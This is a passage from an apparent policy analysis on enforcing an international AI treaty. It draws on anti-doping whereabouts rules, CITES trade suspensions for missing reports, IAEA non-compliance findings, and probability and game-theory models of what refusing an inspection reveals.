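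Requiring three failures before charging an athlete greatly reduces the number of false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that testers visit an honest athlete ten times a year, and that the athlete has a 3% chance of missing each visit because of a delay or a forgotten address update. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 26%, but the chance of three or more is about 0.3%. Among 2,000 such athletes, five or six would still be charged each year. The real number would probably be lower, because athletes with two failures have good reason to be more careful.

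Even this simple counting rule has led to long arguments about dates. In 2019 the American anti-doping agency charged the sprinter Christian Coleman over three failures, in June 2018, January 2019 and April 2019. The first was a filing failure, which the rules dated to the first day of the quarter, 1 April 2018. The third therefore fell just outside the 12-month period, and the agency dropped the case. Coleman won the world 100 metres title that autumn, then missed another test in December, which was his third failure of 2019.

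Coleman said he had been shopping nearby and would have come home if the tester had phoned, but the rules didn't require a call. A tribunal banned him for two years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport cut this to 18 months, partly because a call would have been reasonable and he could have got back in time. He still missed the Tokyo Olympics, although he hadn't failed a drug test. Salwa Eid Naser, the world 400 metres champion, was at first cleared after evidence that a tester had knocked on the wrong door. The same court later overturned that decision and banned her for two years.

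Evading or refusing a test even once normally brings a four-year ban, the same as a positive test for a steroid that the athlete took on purpose. As with refused inspections, a lighter penalty would give those with something to hide a reason to refuse. The Code accepts a compelling justification as a defence, and the ban is two years for an athlete who fails to give a sample without meaning to avoid the test.

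In September 2018 Sun Yang, an Olympic champion swimmer from China, gave blood to testers at his home, then questioned whether they had the proper credentials, the sort of excuse that arms inspectors also hear. The session ended when a guard broke the blood container with a hammer. Swimming's own tribunal let him off with a warning. The Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years because it was his second violation. A Swiss court set that decision aside over one arbitrator's apparent bias, and a new panel settled on four years and three months. In its first decision, the arbitration court distinguished between challenging the testers' credentials while leaving them the sample and destroying the sample. The same distinction applies to a party that complains after an inspection and one that stops it.

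Athletes have mainly objected that the system intrudes on private life and punishes disorganised people as if they were cheats. A group of French athletes and players' unions took the privacy objection to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2018 the court agreed that the whereabouts rules interfered with private and family life but held that public health and fair sport justified the interference. The second objection is harder to dismiss. The shorter ban for whereabouts failures partly answers it by treating them as less serious than a refusal, but two years is a large part of a sprinter's career.

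It is hard to show how much doping these rules prevent. Fewer missed tests would show only that athletes had become better at keeping appointments, and athletes who dope without being caught don't appear in the figures.

### Penalty or help?

It is also hard to separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of help in the treaty records. After each CITES meeting, the secretariat sent reminders to the parties the committee had named. A government that filed on day 50 may have feared losing its trade, or a new official may have first learned of the overdue report from the reminder. The secretariat treated all these parties alike, so there is no comparison group that received a reminder without a threat.

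São Tomé and Príncipe offers weak evidence that penalties aren't the only reason countries file missing reports. It sent its missing reports in early 2025, after nearly three years of suspension. Filing restored very little trade, because a second suspension, imposed for inadequate national law, still blocked all its commercial trade in listed species, according to CITES's *Withdrawal of recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2025). The country may have been working through its obligations one at a time.

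CITES could provide a better test of whether penalties improve reporting. Besides the report that carries a penalty if missed, parties owe a periodic report on how they implement the treaty. According to a table of obligations from about 2017, failure to send the periodic report had never led to compliance measures. A researcher could compare how often the same governments, and often the same offices, sent each report. The comparison would be imperfect because the reports differ in length and difficulty, but it would hold the country constant. Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2022), in *International Environmental Agreements and Imperfect Enforcement*, used CITES for a broader empirical study of imperfectly enforced agreements.

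Comparing treaties is less informative. Montreal has milder consequences for a missing report than CITES and fewer missing reports, but it also has simpler data and a fund whose support developing countries want to keep, so the comparison is only weak evidence that money and training work better than threats. Under Kyoto, by contrast, the prospect of selling units seems to have been a major reason countries complied. It is unclear which approach works better, but a drafter doesn't have to choose, because most of these systems combine support with penalties.

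### What would carry over to AI

An AI treaty could follow the Kyoto Protocol in withholding benefits that depend on the missing information. Under Kyoto, countries without a sound emissions inventory couldn't sell the emission units that depended on it. Similarly, a party that hasn't filed its register of chips could be barred from importing more, since nobody can say where the new ones would go. Tying the consequence to the missing information also makes it easier to defend as a precaution, which matters when the party may be innocent.

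An AI treaty would have to act much faster than CITES. Brunei missed its first deadline in October 2021 and had its trade suspended in January 2024. A delay of more than two years is tolerable for wildlife, because old trade records still help to show whether a species is in decline. A chip register that arrives two years late is nearly useless against training runs that last days or weeks. But a rule that acts within weeks will penalise far more parties that are merely slow. The 60-day period in CITES has allowed 22 of 31 parties to avoid suspension, and an AI treaty could not give a party with a lot of chips nearly as long.

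Governments have put up with CITES suspensions for decades even though their legal basis is shaky. Switzerland, which looks after the treaty's legal documents, often questioned that basis, according to former secretariat staff whom Voigt and Scanlon cite. Some parties threatened to bring a case at the World Trade Organization, but by early 2024 none had. Voigt and Scanlon expected more resistance as CITES took on valuable timber and sharks. Advanced chips are worth far more than either, so the parties to an AI treaty should expect a challenge the first time they use a similar suspension clause. They should write the clause's legal basis into the treaty.

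No great power has been suspended under any of these treaties for a procedural breach. An athlete who retires to avoid the whereabouts rules gives up their career, and must be available for testing for six months before returning. But a state can leave a treaty and go on doing what the treaty regulates. The United States, for example, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and continues to burn oil. A large country with its own chip factories could leave an AI treaty and keep training models, and an import ban would hurt it much less than it would hurt a country that buys all its chips abroad.

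## How the IAEA has decided when a reporting failure is non-compliance

Under CITES, a country can lose trade for failing to submit reports, whatever those reports would have shown. The IAEA has no such rule. When a state leaves nuclear material or a plant out of its declarations, officials and governments have to decide whether the omission amounts to non-compliance. Since 2003 they have also argued about whether a finding of non-compliance obliges the IAEA's Board to report the case to the UN Security Council.

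### "Shall" and "may"

The Board's duty to report non-compliance comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957. The article uses "shall" to make every step compulsory, from the inspectors' first report to the Board's notice to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and the agency's members. On paper, the only matter of judgement is whether non-compliance has occurred.

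The standard safeguards agreement, written after the NPT, is looser and never uses the word "non-compliance". Under paragraph 18, the Board can demand any action from the state that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even during a formal dispute. Under paragraph 19, the Board "may" report an inability to verify, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

Nobody tested this wording in the first three cases. Governments broadly agreed that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had broken their agreements and that the Security Council should know, and Director General Hans Blix called each case non-compliance. Governments disagreed about Iran. Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use the term. According to Findlay, they advised him in November 2003 that he did not, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same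 thing. They also concluded that the Board could act without a finding of non-compliance and could choose whether to report any finding it made. The agency did not share this opinion with the Board.

Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser to the IAEA, defends the result by arguing that a state's duties come from its own safeguards agreement, so paragraph 19 governs. She points out that some states with safeguards agreements are not members of the agency, so reporting them cannot depend on its Statute. Opponents reply that the Statute binds the Board whoever the other party is.

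Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reads the negotiating history in the opposite way. He argues that the negotiators doubted inspectors could ever prove diversion, so they wrote "may" to let the Board report a state on strong suspicion, not to let it withhold a finding of non-compliance. This reading fits paragraph 19 better, since the paragraph deals with cases where the agency can't be sure. But even a Board that accepts its duty to report can wait for months, because the Statute sets no time limit, as Carlson had noted in 2009. A drafter who writes "shall report" therefore needs to add a deadline in days.

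### The cases

By 2015, according to Findlay's count, the agency's staff had reported eight states to the Board for violating safeguards agreements. Iran appears twice below because the Board made a second finding against it in 2025.

| State | What it had not reported or explained | Words used | Vote on the finding | Was the Security Council told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Work towards nuclear weapons | Director General and Board: non-compliance | 31 to 1, 3 abstentions | Yes, though it already knew |
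| Romania, 1992 | Separation of 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Director General and Board: non-compliance | None; statement by the chair | Yes, for information |
| North Korea, 1993 | Some of its plutonium production | Director General and Board: non-compliance | 28 to 2, 4 abstentions | Yes, within a week |
| Libya, 2004 | An enrichment programme | Director General: breach. Board: non-compliance | No recorded vote | Yes, for information |
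| South Korea, 2004 | Experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation | Both: failure to report, serious concern | No finding | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium conversion and irradiation experiments | Both: failures to report, concern | No finding | No |
| Iran, 2003–06 | Uranium imports, enrichment tests, plutonium separation | Director General: failures, breaches. Board: non-compliance | 22 to 1, 12 abstentions | Yes, more than four months after the finding |
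| Syria, 2011 | A reactor | Director General: none of these. Board: non-compliance | 17 to 6, 11 abstentions | Yes |
| Iran, 2025–26 | The origin of uranium traces at undeclared sites | Board: non-compliance | 19 to 3 | Yes, almost 15 months after the finding |

Every case in the table includes a failure to report or explain something, so such a failure can't explain why the IAEA found some states in non-compliance but not South Korea and Egypt. Carlson compared the first seven cases, before Syria's, and judged that all of them involved undeclared production of plutonium or other material usable in weapons, though Egypt did not separate any. In Carlson's view, the five states found in non-compliance differed from the other two in showing an intention to scale up, and all five had existing or planned nuclear programmes that might have had elements related to weapons.

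Votes for a finding of non-compliance fell from 31 in the case of Iraq in 1991 to 17 in the case of Syria in 2011. Findlay takes the decline as a sign that the Board had become more political, but the evidence was also less complete in Syria, where the reactor no longer existed, than in Iraq. The Syrian resolution passed with fewer than half of the 35 governors in favour because so many abstained. If a finding had required 24 votes, two-thirds of the whole Board, the resolutions of 2005, 2011 and 2025 would all have failed. If a treaty makes a penalty depend on a vote, its drafters therefore have to decide how to count abstentions.

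### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's first breach was a missed deadline. It joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but did so only in April 1992, nearly five years late. Findlay considers this a violation of the NPT. The IAEA could not find North Korea in non-compliance, because it judges compliance with safeguards agreements and North Korea did not yet have one. An AI treaty that left the terms of inspection to later side agreements would have the same gap.

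North Korea filed its first declaration ahead of schedule, on 4 May 1992. Inspectors arrived three weeks later and analysed the declared plutonium. The results did not fit North Korea's account of when the material had been in a reactor and pointed to at least one earlier, undeclared round of plutonium extraction.

The initial difference was only 60 grams, below the agency's technical threshold of 100 grams for a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted to tell the Director General, Hans Blix, anyway. He suspected there was more undeclared material, and North Korea had been evasive even before its agreement took effect. After considerable debate, the staff told Blix. A trigger set at 100 grams would have missed the first sign of what became a nuclear weapons programme.

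Blix spent the following months looking for a quiet solution. During the fourth inspection he phoned the chief inspector at Yongbyon and told him to ask the North Koreans to declare their waste stores. In December he asked for "visits" to two suspected waste sites, a milder term than "special inspection". By February 1993 the agency had evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong about the source, amount and type of its plutonium. Blix then formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused.

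He took the refusal to a closed Board meeting on 22 February. Members saw American satellite images of a trench running from the plutonium laboratory to an underground waste tank. This was the first time the Board had seen a government's intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. A few days later, the Board unanimously used the language of paragraph 18 to call access to the two sites "essential and urgent", but it did not yet accuse North Korea of non-compliance.

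On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. Blix reported non-compliance on 31 March, and the Board made its finding the next day, with China and Libya opposed. The resolution cited both Article XII.C and paragraph 19 as requiring a report, and Blix delivered one to the Security Council on 6 April. China would not accept a demand that North Korea return to compliance, so on 11 May the Council merely called on it to do so. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

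The IAEA has not followed the Statute's sequence as closely in any later case as it did with North Korea. Even then, ten months passed between the first inspection and the finding of non-compliance, and North Korea had several chances to correct its false declaration. The Board acted only after North Korea had also refused an inspection that might have tested the declaration, and it still did not know how much plutonium had been left out.

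### Iran, 2002–06

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group accused the government of building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei and his inspectors visited in February 2003, and Iran admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant. But it argued that it did not have to report the plant yet, because its arrangements with the IAEA required notice only 180 days before nuclear material entered a plant. Every other state with such arrangements had accepted a newer rule that required it to report a plant as soon as it planned one. Iran had not accepted that rule, so it had a reasonable legal argument about Natanz.

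Iran had no such defence for its other omissions. It had imported uranium for enrichment without telling the IAEA. New Paradigms Forum's *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* describes enrichment tests at a workshop called Kalaye, the use of undeclared uranium metal, and secret experiments in separating plutonium. Iran had tried to hide some of the Kalaye tests by claiming that the missing uranium had evaporated from leaky valves.

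IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei's first report on Iran, in June 2003, listed "failures" to report material and facilities on time. His third, in November, described "breaches" and a pattern of concealment. The United States wanted the IAEA's Board of Governors to find Iran in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had told Iran that the Board could deal with the matter itself if Iran cooperated. The Board's resolution that month repeated ElBaradei's words, "failures" and "breaches", but did not find Iran in non-compliance.

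For almost two years, governments used the lack of a non-compliance finding against Iran as a bargaining chip. Iran had promised the three European governments in October 2003 that it would suspend enrichment. When that deal collapsed, it agreed to a new suspension in November 2004, on condition that they would not support sending its case to the Security Council. In the first half of 2005, ElBaradei gave the Board no written report on Iran, and his deputy briefed it orally instead. Findlay presumes this was meant to give the new deal time. The deal still failed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election that June and the new government resumed uranium conversion, a step before enrichment.

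On 24 September 2005 the Board declared that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance. Most dated from before October 2003, and ElBaradei had been describing them since that year. The main change since then was that the Europeans had lost patience.

Even then the Board did not inform the Council. Russia and China objected, so the Europeans took the referral out of their draft. In November the Board waited again, for a Russian proposal to enrich uranium for Iran in Russia. Iran rejected the proposal and removed IAEA seals at Natanz, and in early February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council. The resolution mentioned neither "non-compliance" nor Article XII.C. Carlson dates the finding to 2006, while Findlay dates it to September 2005. If the finding had automatically triggered a consequence, specialists could have disagreed by four months about when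 it began.

The delay had some benefits. Iran let inspectors use the wider access of the additional protocol, which produced much of the new information in ElBaradei's reports, and it suspended enrichment for part of the time. As soon as the Board reported it, Iran announced that it would stop applying the protocol. An automatic referral in 2003 might have ended that access two years earlier or made Iran comply sooner, and nobody can tell which from a single case.

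### Iran, 2025–26

The second finding, on 12 June 2025, concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the IAEA had spent years asking Iran to explain. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. Informing the Security Council required another resolution (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). The Board did not adopt one until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions.

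By then, Iran was keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites and had not accounted for its enriched uranium, which were more urgent problems than the traces. The September resolution cited both the old finding and a June 2026 resolution that told Iran to declare its remaining stock. So the Board used a finding about unexplained traces to bring the Council a newer and more serious dispute about inspectors' access. Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it.

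### South Korea and Egypt, 2004–05

South Korea disclosed its own breach in August 2004. As it submitted its first declaration under the additional protocol, it told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned of uranium conversion in the 1980s, a plutonium separation experiment early in that decade, and another enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981. The government said it had not known about or authorised the work.

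ElBaradei called South Korea's failures to report "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed in November but adopted no resolution. Its chair noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The agency's public statement for 2004 grouped South Korea with Iran and Libya, without naming it. Three years later, the agency concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

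Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department at the time, thought this was too lenient. According to Findlay, Goldschmidt pointed out that South Korea had denied separating plutonium in 1999, had refused requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, and had left some conversion work out of its August 2004 disclosure. These were more than administrative mistakes, and the Board should have given them more weight.

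IAEA staff noticed scientific publications describing nuclear work that Egypt had not declared. The work included uranium conversion and the irradiation of uranium targets, some of it 15 to 40 years earlier. In February 2005 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported "repeated failures" to declare material and facilities. The Board endorsed his report without deciding whether Egypt was in non-compliance, and he never sent it another report on Egypt.

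Carlson attributes both countries' failures to insufficient training, weak regulation and similar problems. That is plausible for Egypt, where ElBaradei described rooms at the research centre that nobody had opened in a decade. He said Egyptian officials had tried to delay the first inspection because they were embarrassed and wanted to clean up. An automatic trigger could not have distinguished this delay from one meant to remove evidence, and the inspectors couldn't easily have done so either without finding out what the rooms had held.

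### How officials came to avoid the word

Blix used "non-compliance" in all three cases he reported. In the five that followed, up to 2015, neither ElBaradei nor his successor, Yukiya Amano, used the term to accuse a state. ElBaradei explained that he chose "breach" or "violation" to avoid prejudicing the Board. If he wrote "non-compliance", governors would be under pressure to repeat it, and many believed that Article XII.C would then require a report to the Security Council. He feared that Iran would respond as North Korea just had, by leaving the NPT.

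When an official word seems to trigger a serious consequence automatically, officials who doubt the consequence is warranted have a reason to avoid the word. Rockwood's simpler explanation for the change in 2003 is that governments had agreed about the earlier cases but disagreed about Iran. That disagreement probably started the change, but it doesn't explain why the argument was over vocabulary when the lawyers thought "breach" meant the same thing as "non-compliance".

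The Libyan case of March 2004 supports the first explanation. Libya had voluntarily disclosed a secret enrichment programme that had run for more than a decade, and it was giving the programme up. ElBaradei wrote "breach", but the Board, which had avoided "non-compliance" over Iran four months earlier, used that term for Libya. Governments no longer needed a euphemism because the consequence was mild. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised the country's cooperation.

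The problem could get worse if other agreements also attached consequences to a finding of non-compliance. In 2009, Carlson noted that governments were discussing schemes to guarantee supplies of reactor fuel, and that a state found in non-compliance would not qualify. Each added consequence gives governors friendly to a state another reason to call its conduct a "failure" instead.

An older precedent suggests a way around this. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Both countries had begun using fuel that was not under safeguards. He made clear that he was not reporting a breach. Findlay credits the political pressure that followed with persuading both governments to accept additional safeguards. The agency can report an inability to verify more easily than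 non-compliance because it doesn't have to accuse anyone, and such a report can still lead a government to act.

A drafter could therefore attach a consequence to a recorded event, such as an inspection that did not start within 72 hours, so that no official has to declare non-compliance first. This would reduce the incentive to use euphemisms but not remove it. Officials can also soften the description of an event, as Blix did when he requested "visits". If calling an access request an inspection starts a 72-hour clock, a cautious director may call it a consultation. The treaty would have to say that any written request for access to a registered site starts the clock, whatever the request is called.

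### Goldschmidt's default rule

Goldschmidt has pressed hardest for a stricter process. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he asked why the Board did not send the cases of South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council. In *Safeguards Noncompliance* (2010), he called the international response to such cases the weakest link in the regime. He proposed that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance "unless explicitly stated otherwise", and automatically pass it to the Council. He also wanted the Board to make belated findings on South Korea and Egypt and report them for information.

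Goldschmidt's rule would have covered every state in the table. Iran's case would have gone to the UN Security Council in June 2003, over two and a half years earlier than it did. The rule would also make the word "non-compliance" harder to avoid. A Director General can currently stay silent about non-compliance, but under the rule silence would count as an accusation. To spare a state, the Director General would have to write that its conduct was not non-compliance and defend that statement to the Board.

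Findlay objects that this exception is a loophole and could leave matters as they are. A bigger weakness is that the rule applies only when someone writes a report. Blix told the Board about Romania orally, and ElBaradei relied on oral briefings about Iran for half of 2005. If every written report could send a state to the Security Council, directors would have good reason to brief governors orally instead. The rule would need to cover oral statements too, or require a written report whenever a problem remained unresolved for a fixed period.

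### Guidelines or case law

Carlson prefers guidelines that help the Board judge whether a breach matters for proliferation. The Board would consider, for example, whether undeclared work involved producing plutonium or enriched uranium, whether the state planned to expand it, whether there was a pattern of breaches, and whether the state was obstructing inspectors.

"The smoking gun is the failure to declare nuclear material," Carlson wrote, meaning that once the Board determines that a state intentionally left material out, the Board should initially presume that the purpose was not peaceful unless the state shows otherwise. In 2022, he treated a refusal to cooperate more strictly. He argued that if a state prevents the agency from doing its work and makes no honest effort to find an alternative, that alone justifies a finding of non-compliance, whether or not anyone has diverted material.

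His factors fit the cases well, but he chose them after the first seven decisions, and his government had argued that South Korea's breaches did not amount to non-compliance. Syria is a fairer test because the Board decided that case two years after he published the factors. Syria had secretly built a reactor and obstructed the investigation, so the factors pointed to a finding of non-compliance, which is what the Board found.

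South Korea is a less clear case. Carlson recorded no obstruction there, despite the refused visits that troubled Goldschmidt. He later told Findlay that one refusal looked suspicious but was legally defensible, because the additional protocol was not yet in force. Two careful officials could therefore apply the same guideline to the same facts and disagree.

Guidelines would also have done little to shorten the delay over Iran. Carlson himself thought Iran's non-compliance was already clear in 2003, and even with a better definition, governments would still have worried about the consequences.

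Peter Jenkins, who was Britain's governor on the Board in 2005, defended discretion in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He answered an international commission that had criticised the delay of nearly three years over Iran. Instead of a definition, he wanted the Board to build up something like case law. According to Findlay, he identified five features that the cases reported to the Council had in common:

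- The undeclared work was related to producing material for weapons.
- Nuclear material was missing from safeguards.
- The state had a policy of concealment.
- The omission or diversion was deliberate.
- There was evidence, or at least grounds to suspect, that the state wanted the capacity to produce nuclear weapons.

Jenkins warned that a case might one day fall outside any precise definition and still threaten international peace. Syria's case came close to that within a year. The Board based its finding on the undeclared reactor and Syria's failure to supply the design, not on missing nuclear material. Amano had concluded only that the building was "very likely" a reactor. If the Board had required all five of Jenkins's features, Syria would have had a good argument that its case lacked the second.

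Syria's case also shows that a failure to declare can be the whole basis of a finding. But the agency first had to establish that there had been something to declare, which took almost three years from its first visit to the site, as well as satellite images from other governments and soil samples. Proving this procedural breach was about as hard as proving a substantive one.

Findlay agrees with Jenkins about definitions, because a state would contest almost every term in them, from "significant" to "obstructed". He also thinks governors are better placed than diplomats in New York to judge a safeguards case. The cases in the table give his position mixed support. Discretion let the Board treat Libya, which was dismantling its programme, differently from North Korea, but it also let governments trade away a finding on Iran that the evidence had supported for two years.

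### The charge of favouritism

Because the Board has discretion, people may suspect it of protecting its friends. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria were all at odds with the United States when the Board found them in non-compliance, and Libya had been until shortly before. The Board made no such finding against South Korea, an American ally, or Egypt, the home country of Mohamed ElBaradei, who was then the IAEA's Director General.

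There is little sign that ElBaradei shielded Egypt. Its government had not backed him for his job, and he was reportedly keen to pursue the case. When Egypt's ambassador later accused the agency of incompetence over a separate discovery of enriched uranium particles, ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's failings, and a conciliatory letter arrived within days.

The evidence of political motives is stronger in South Korea's case. Officials on the State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran, and South Korea lobbied in Washington against being reported. The American ambassador then told the Board that the violation was not worth taking to the Security Council. There were also political motives for reporting South Korea. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested doing so, and others suspected that he wanted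 a precedent to use against Iran.

This does not prove that a neutral Board would have decided differently, because most of the states the Board found in non-compliance also had much larger programmes. The table includes no American ally with a large secret programme and no adversary caught with only a few milligrams of nuclear material, so it cannot separate the effect of political alignment from that of programme size.

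In the case closest to South Korea's, the Board reported Romania to the Security Council for an experiment with 100 milligrams of plutonium. South Korea's work was comparable in scale but was not reported, a difference that is hard to justify on quantity alone. But Romania's new government had disclosed the breach and asked for the inspection, partly, according to ElBaradei, to discredit the dictator it had replaced. Unlike South Korea, it had no reason to lobby against a finding.

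The Board could have avoided much of the suspicion by reporting South Korea and Egypt for information, as it had reported Romania in 1992 and Libya only months before. Findlay has doubts about automatic rules but recommends that the Board do this in every case, however minor. An AI treaty could make such reports the default. Each finding would go to all parties within, say, 14 days, with no request for action, and governments that wanted a penalty would have to propose one separately.

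## What a procedural breach says about a hidden violation

North Korea and South Korea both failed to declare nuclear work to the IAEA, but only North Korea went on to build a bomb. A procedural breach can therefore be evidence of a hidden violation without proving one. The evidence is weaker if innocent parties often commit the same breach, or if they would lose a lot by complying.

### An illustration with 50 parties

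Suppose an AI treaty has 50 parties, and two of them are secretly training models above the limit. In a given year, 30% of the honest parties and 40% of the cheats file their chip registers late, while 2% of the honest parties and 60% of the cheats keep inspectors out of a site for 30 days. These figures are invented, although the 30% is close to the share of states that had trouble with their declarations to the IAEA in the years up to 2019.

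In an average year, 14.4 of the 48 honest parties and 0.8 of the two cheats file late. The chance that a late filer is cheating is therefore 0.8 out of 15.2, or about 5%. The chance for any party is 4%, so filing late is almost no evidence of cheating. Refusing an inspection is much stronger evidence. On average, 0.96 honest parties and 1.2 cheats refuse, so the chance that a refuser is cheating is about 56%.

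| Trigger | Honest parties caught per year | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Chance that a party caught is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late register | 14.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Access refused for 30 days | 0.96 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 56% |

The first rule flags 18 honest parties for every cheat. The second flags slightly fewer honest parties than cheats, but it misses the 40% of cheats who let the inspectors in and hope they find nothing.

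Working in odds makes the sum quicker and makes it easy to try other assumptions. The odds that a given party is cheating start at 2 to 48, or 1 to 24. A cheat is 30 times as likely as an honest party to refuse access, so a refusal multiplies the odds by 30, giving 30 to 24. A cheat is only 1.33 times as likely to file late, so lateness barely changes the odds.

| Assumption changed | Chance that a refuser is cheating |
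|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| One party cheats, not two | 38% |
| Five parties cheat | 77% |
| 0.5% of honest parties refuse | 83% |
| 3% of honest parties refuse | 45% |
| 10% of honest parties refuse | 20% |
| 20% of cheats refuse | 29% |

The result is very sensitive to how often honest parties refuse, which nobody will know when the treaty starts. According to Carlson, international fact-finders usually ask whether something is more likely than not. A refusal would meet that standard if 2% of honest parties refused, but not if 3% did. The rate would also change with events. In a year of air strikes, many honest governments might close their sites, so a refusal would be weaker evidence than in a quiet year.

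Repeated breaches are weaker evidence of cheating than they seem, because they can share a cause. Three late registers in a row would raise the chance of cheating to about 9%, but only if each delay had a separate cause, and an understaffed office is late every time. Two refusals would raise it to 97%, but not if a single war caused both.

A good trigger will also change the behaviour that the calculation depends on. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* makes this point about Cold War arms control, when American officials wanted systems that would give unambiguous evidence about the Soviet Union. A more reliable system gives an inspector more reason to trust a suspicious sign, but it also deters cheating, so the inspector has more reason to doubt that the other side is cheating. Suppose a penalty for refusal halves both the number of cheats and the share of honest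 parties that refuse. The probability that a refuser is a cheat is then 55%, almost exactly the same as before, even though the treaty is working much better.

### When silence looks like guilt

People often treat a refusal as close to a confession. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a formal economic argument for this in 1981, using the case of sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how the argument works for companies. The firm with the best news discloses it. Investors then know that any silent firm has worse news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

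The same reasoning applies to inspections. Imagine ten parties that have hidden 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000 chips, and suppose each can invite inspectors to confirm its number. If nobody does, outsiders will assume that each has hidden the average, 4,500. The party with none therefore invites inspectors. The average for the other nine rises to 5,000, which gives the party with 1,000 a reason to do the same. This continues until only the party with 9,000 has not invited inspectors, and outsiders can infer how many chips it has hidden.

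The argument works only if disclosure is easy and credible to outsiders. Outsiders must also know that the silent party has the information, and a government that has never counted the chips in its private data centres has nothing to reveal. Finally, the silent party must know what its audience would consider good news. If it doesn't, saying nothing may be safest, as the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests.

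Arms inspections can fail most of these conditions. An operator with valuable model weights may lose something by admitting inspectors even if it has broken no rule. A state may also refuse inspections out of pride. Iraq rejected long-term monitoring as a breach of its sovereignty for two years after the 1991 Gulf War, then accepted it in the hope of getting sanctions lifted.

When a country faces security threats, its refusal to admit inspectors may be no evidence of a hidden violation. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small country that may have acquired advanced weapons and must decide whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that would attack an unarmed country but usually not an armed one.

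An unarmed country has a reason to refuse inspection, because proof of its weakness would invite an opportunistic big power to attack. An armed country also has a reason to refuse, because the big power could take its weapons as a sign that its leader is reckless enough to share them with terrorists, and attack for that reason. The model therefore has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, in which armed and unarmed countries both refuse. In that equilibrium, a refusal reveals nothing about whether a country has weapons. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone discloses, so it can't predict what a particular country will do.

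Baliga and Sjöström also find that inspections can give a weak country more reason to arm, because it knows inspectors will reveal its weakness. Under some conditions, both sides do better if the big power tolerates some doubt.

A government that has fallen behind in AI might similarly want its rivals to overestimate it. This motive is probably less common than in the nuclear case, because a rumoured data centre is a poor deterrent. An honest party seems more likely to refuse inspections out of fear that the inspectors' reports would guide an attack, a concern Iran has raised.

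### What a guilty party would choose

A cheat faces a simpler choice. Suppose it would lose 100 in trade and reputation if exposed, and inspectors would have an 80% chance of finding the violation. Its expected loss from admitting them is then 80, so it refuses if the penalty for refusing is 30. In inspection games generally, a guilty party prefers to refuse whenever the penalty for refusing is smaller than the expected loss from admitting inspectors.

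The example also includes two honest parties. One would lose only 5 in trade secrets, so it admits the inspectors. The other fears that an enemy will use the inspectors' data to choose targets, and puts that loss at 50.

| Penalty for refusing | Honest party worried about secrets (5) | Honest party worried about attack (50) | Cheat (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
| 60 | Admits | Admits | Refuses |
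| 90 | Admits | Admits | Admits |

With a penalty of 60, a refusal nearly proves a violation. A penalty of 90 is better still, even though a refusal is then no longer useful as evidence, because a cheat does better by admitting the inspectors, who can then check for a violation directly. Anti-doping officials aim for this outcome when they punish a refusal as severely as deliberate doping. Under such a treaty, the few parties that still refused would be those with the most to protect, and some of them would be innocent.

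Nobody can observe how much a penalty would hurt a particular country. The same penalty might be a loss of 90 for a country that imports all its chips and 10 for one that makes its own. A refusal would then be weak evidence of whether the first country is cheating, but quite consistent with cheating by the second, so assigning a single probability of cheating to all refusers would be misleading.

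### Iraq in 2002–03

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. Inspectors left in December 1998, after years of obstruction and shortly before American and British air strikes. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply.

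Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes and of its civilian work in the same fields. It also had to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site. The resolution's fourth paragraph said that false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, which left it unclear whether a breach required both. According to the press summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), any false statement or omission was enough.

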